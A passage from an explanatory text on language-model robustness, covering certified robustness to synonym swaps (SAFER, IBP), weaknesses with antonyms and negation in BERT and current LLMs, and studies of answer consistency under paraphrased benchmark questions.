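SAFER training made the models less sensitive to synonyms, as intended, but also less sensitive to antonyms. This may be partly due to the synonym lists. Chen and colleagues built them from each word's nearest neighbours among GloVe vectors, where opposites can be close together, so some training examples may have taught the models to ignore antonyms. The experiment does not show whether a carefully checked list would have the same effect.

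The results for negation were less clear. SAFER training made models more likely to miss an added or removed "not" on QQP, but had no significant effect on MNLI.

The trade-off can be avoided. Chen and colleagues also trained models to give a text and its synonym variants similar internal vectors, and to give its antonym variants different ones. For BERT on MNLI, the better version of this method reduced the success rate of antonym attacks to 34.3% and of synonym attacks to 25.7%, with no loss of accuracy. Both rates are lower than with ordinary training, although SAFER training still protects better against synonym attacks.

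### Necessary but not sufficient

Jia and colleagues write that a model must be robust to word replacements to truly understand language, but that this robustness is not enough for understanding.

A classifier's decisions can be robust to word changes even if it misses differences in meaning. After training with interval bound propagation (IBP), a bag-of-words network had robustness certificates for most of its decisions on IMDB, but it ignores word order, so it gives "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" the same score.

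Whether robustness is necessary for understanding depends on the list of replacements. If a poor substitute changes the correct label, a model that understands the text should change its answer.

A certificate rules out every counterexample among the variants it covers, while testing a sample can miss some. If a classifier correctly labels 1,000 randomly chosen variants of a text, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of all the variants are counterexamples, and someone trying to get past a spam filter needs only one.

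However, this protection covers only texts within the neighbourhood. A spammer who knows that a filter is robust to listed synonyms can rewrite the whole sentence. Tests with linguistic rules can reveal weaknesses outside the neighbourhood, but they cannot prove that none remain.

### Negation in current language models

Large language models were trained on far more text than BERT, but they still make many mistakes with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". They counted how often a model that had answered the first question correctly gave the same answer to the second.

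The eight models repeated their original answers in 37% to 71% of cases, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 at about 40%. Among the open models, repetition was more common when the model was more confident in its original answer, although knowing the answer should make it easier to avoid repeating it.

The questions are unusual. A person might take the "not" for a slip and answer "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and clear but did not require them to sound natural, so the error rates may be higher than they would be on ordinary text.

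*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems with more natural sentences, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a …". Six open models scored a correct answer higher than an incorrect one in 92% to 97% of sentences without negation, but in only 45% to 58% of those with it.

Adding the negation did move the models' scores towards the answer that was now correct in at least 95% of the pairs, but often not far enough to change which answer scored higher. An unchanged answer therefore does not show that a model has ignored a word. Zhou and colleagues attribute many of the errors to attention in later layers, which favours words that often occur together, such as "fly" and "bird". Switching off this attention raised accuracy on negated sentences to between 64% and 69%.

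Training can correct much of the problem. Yoon and colleagues trained the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 to move further from its original answer when it had been more confident in that answer. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97% on the kind of question used in training, and from 47% to 85% on five other sets of questions. General ability hardly changed.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy can also differ greatly depending on whether a prompt expresses the same negation with a prefix, such as "un-", or with the word "not".

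### Rewording a question

Paraphrasing tests the opposite requirement, that a model's answer should stay the same when only the wording changes. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that most models lose accuracy on paraphrased test questions, but that their ranking stays largely the same.

Such averages hide many changes in individual answers. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models several paraphrases of each question, with random variation in the answers switched off. They filtered the paraphrases automatically, and people who checked about 1,250 of them agreed in 92% to 98% of cases that the meaning was the same. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

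| Questions | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Questions with conflicting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% |

Results conflict if, for example, the model answers one wording correctly and another incorrectly. On the two sets of factual questions, declining to answer counts as a separate result, so some conflicts are between a wrong answer and no answer. Faghih and colleagues found that larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent, but they still gave some conflicting results.

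Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, measured something closer to robust accuracy. They used a language model to write about 20 rewordings of each problem, and counted a problem as solved in the worst case only if the tested model answered every version correctly. The open model Phi-4 solved 93.4% of GSM8K problems in their original wording, but 38.2% in the worst case.

Phi-4 could show this drop while still answering most rewordings correctly. A model with a 95% chance of answering each version correctly, independently of the others, would get the original and all 20 rewordings right only 34% of the time. A few faulty rewordings can also sharply lower the worst-case figure. A language model checked that each rewording kept the correct answer, but Thakur and colleagues did not compare its judgements with people's. When other models wrote and checked the rewordings,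 the average drop across all the models and tests fell from 46 points to between 34 and 36.

Even this worst case covers only the rewordings that someone generated, so it is an upper bound on accuracy over all possible rewordings, just as accuracy under attack is for word replacements. No certificate provides a lower bound for rewordings.

Newer models may be more consistent. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports average consistency scores between 0.93 and 0.97 out of 1, both for repeated prompts and for five reformulations of each question. The study used only 15 questions, all about H5N1 bird flu. The scores measure how similar the answers were in meaning, so a model that gave the same wrong answer every time would also score highly.
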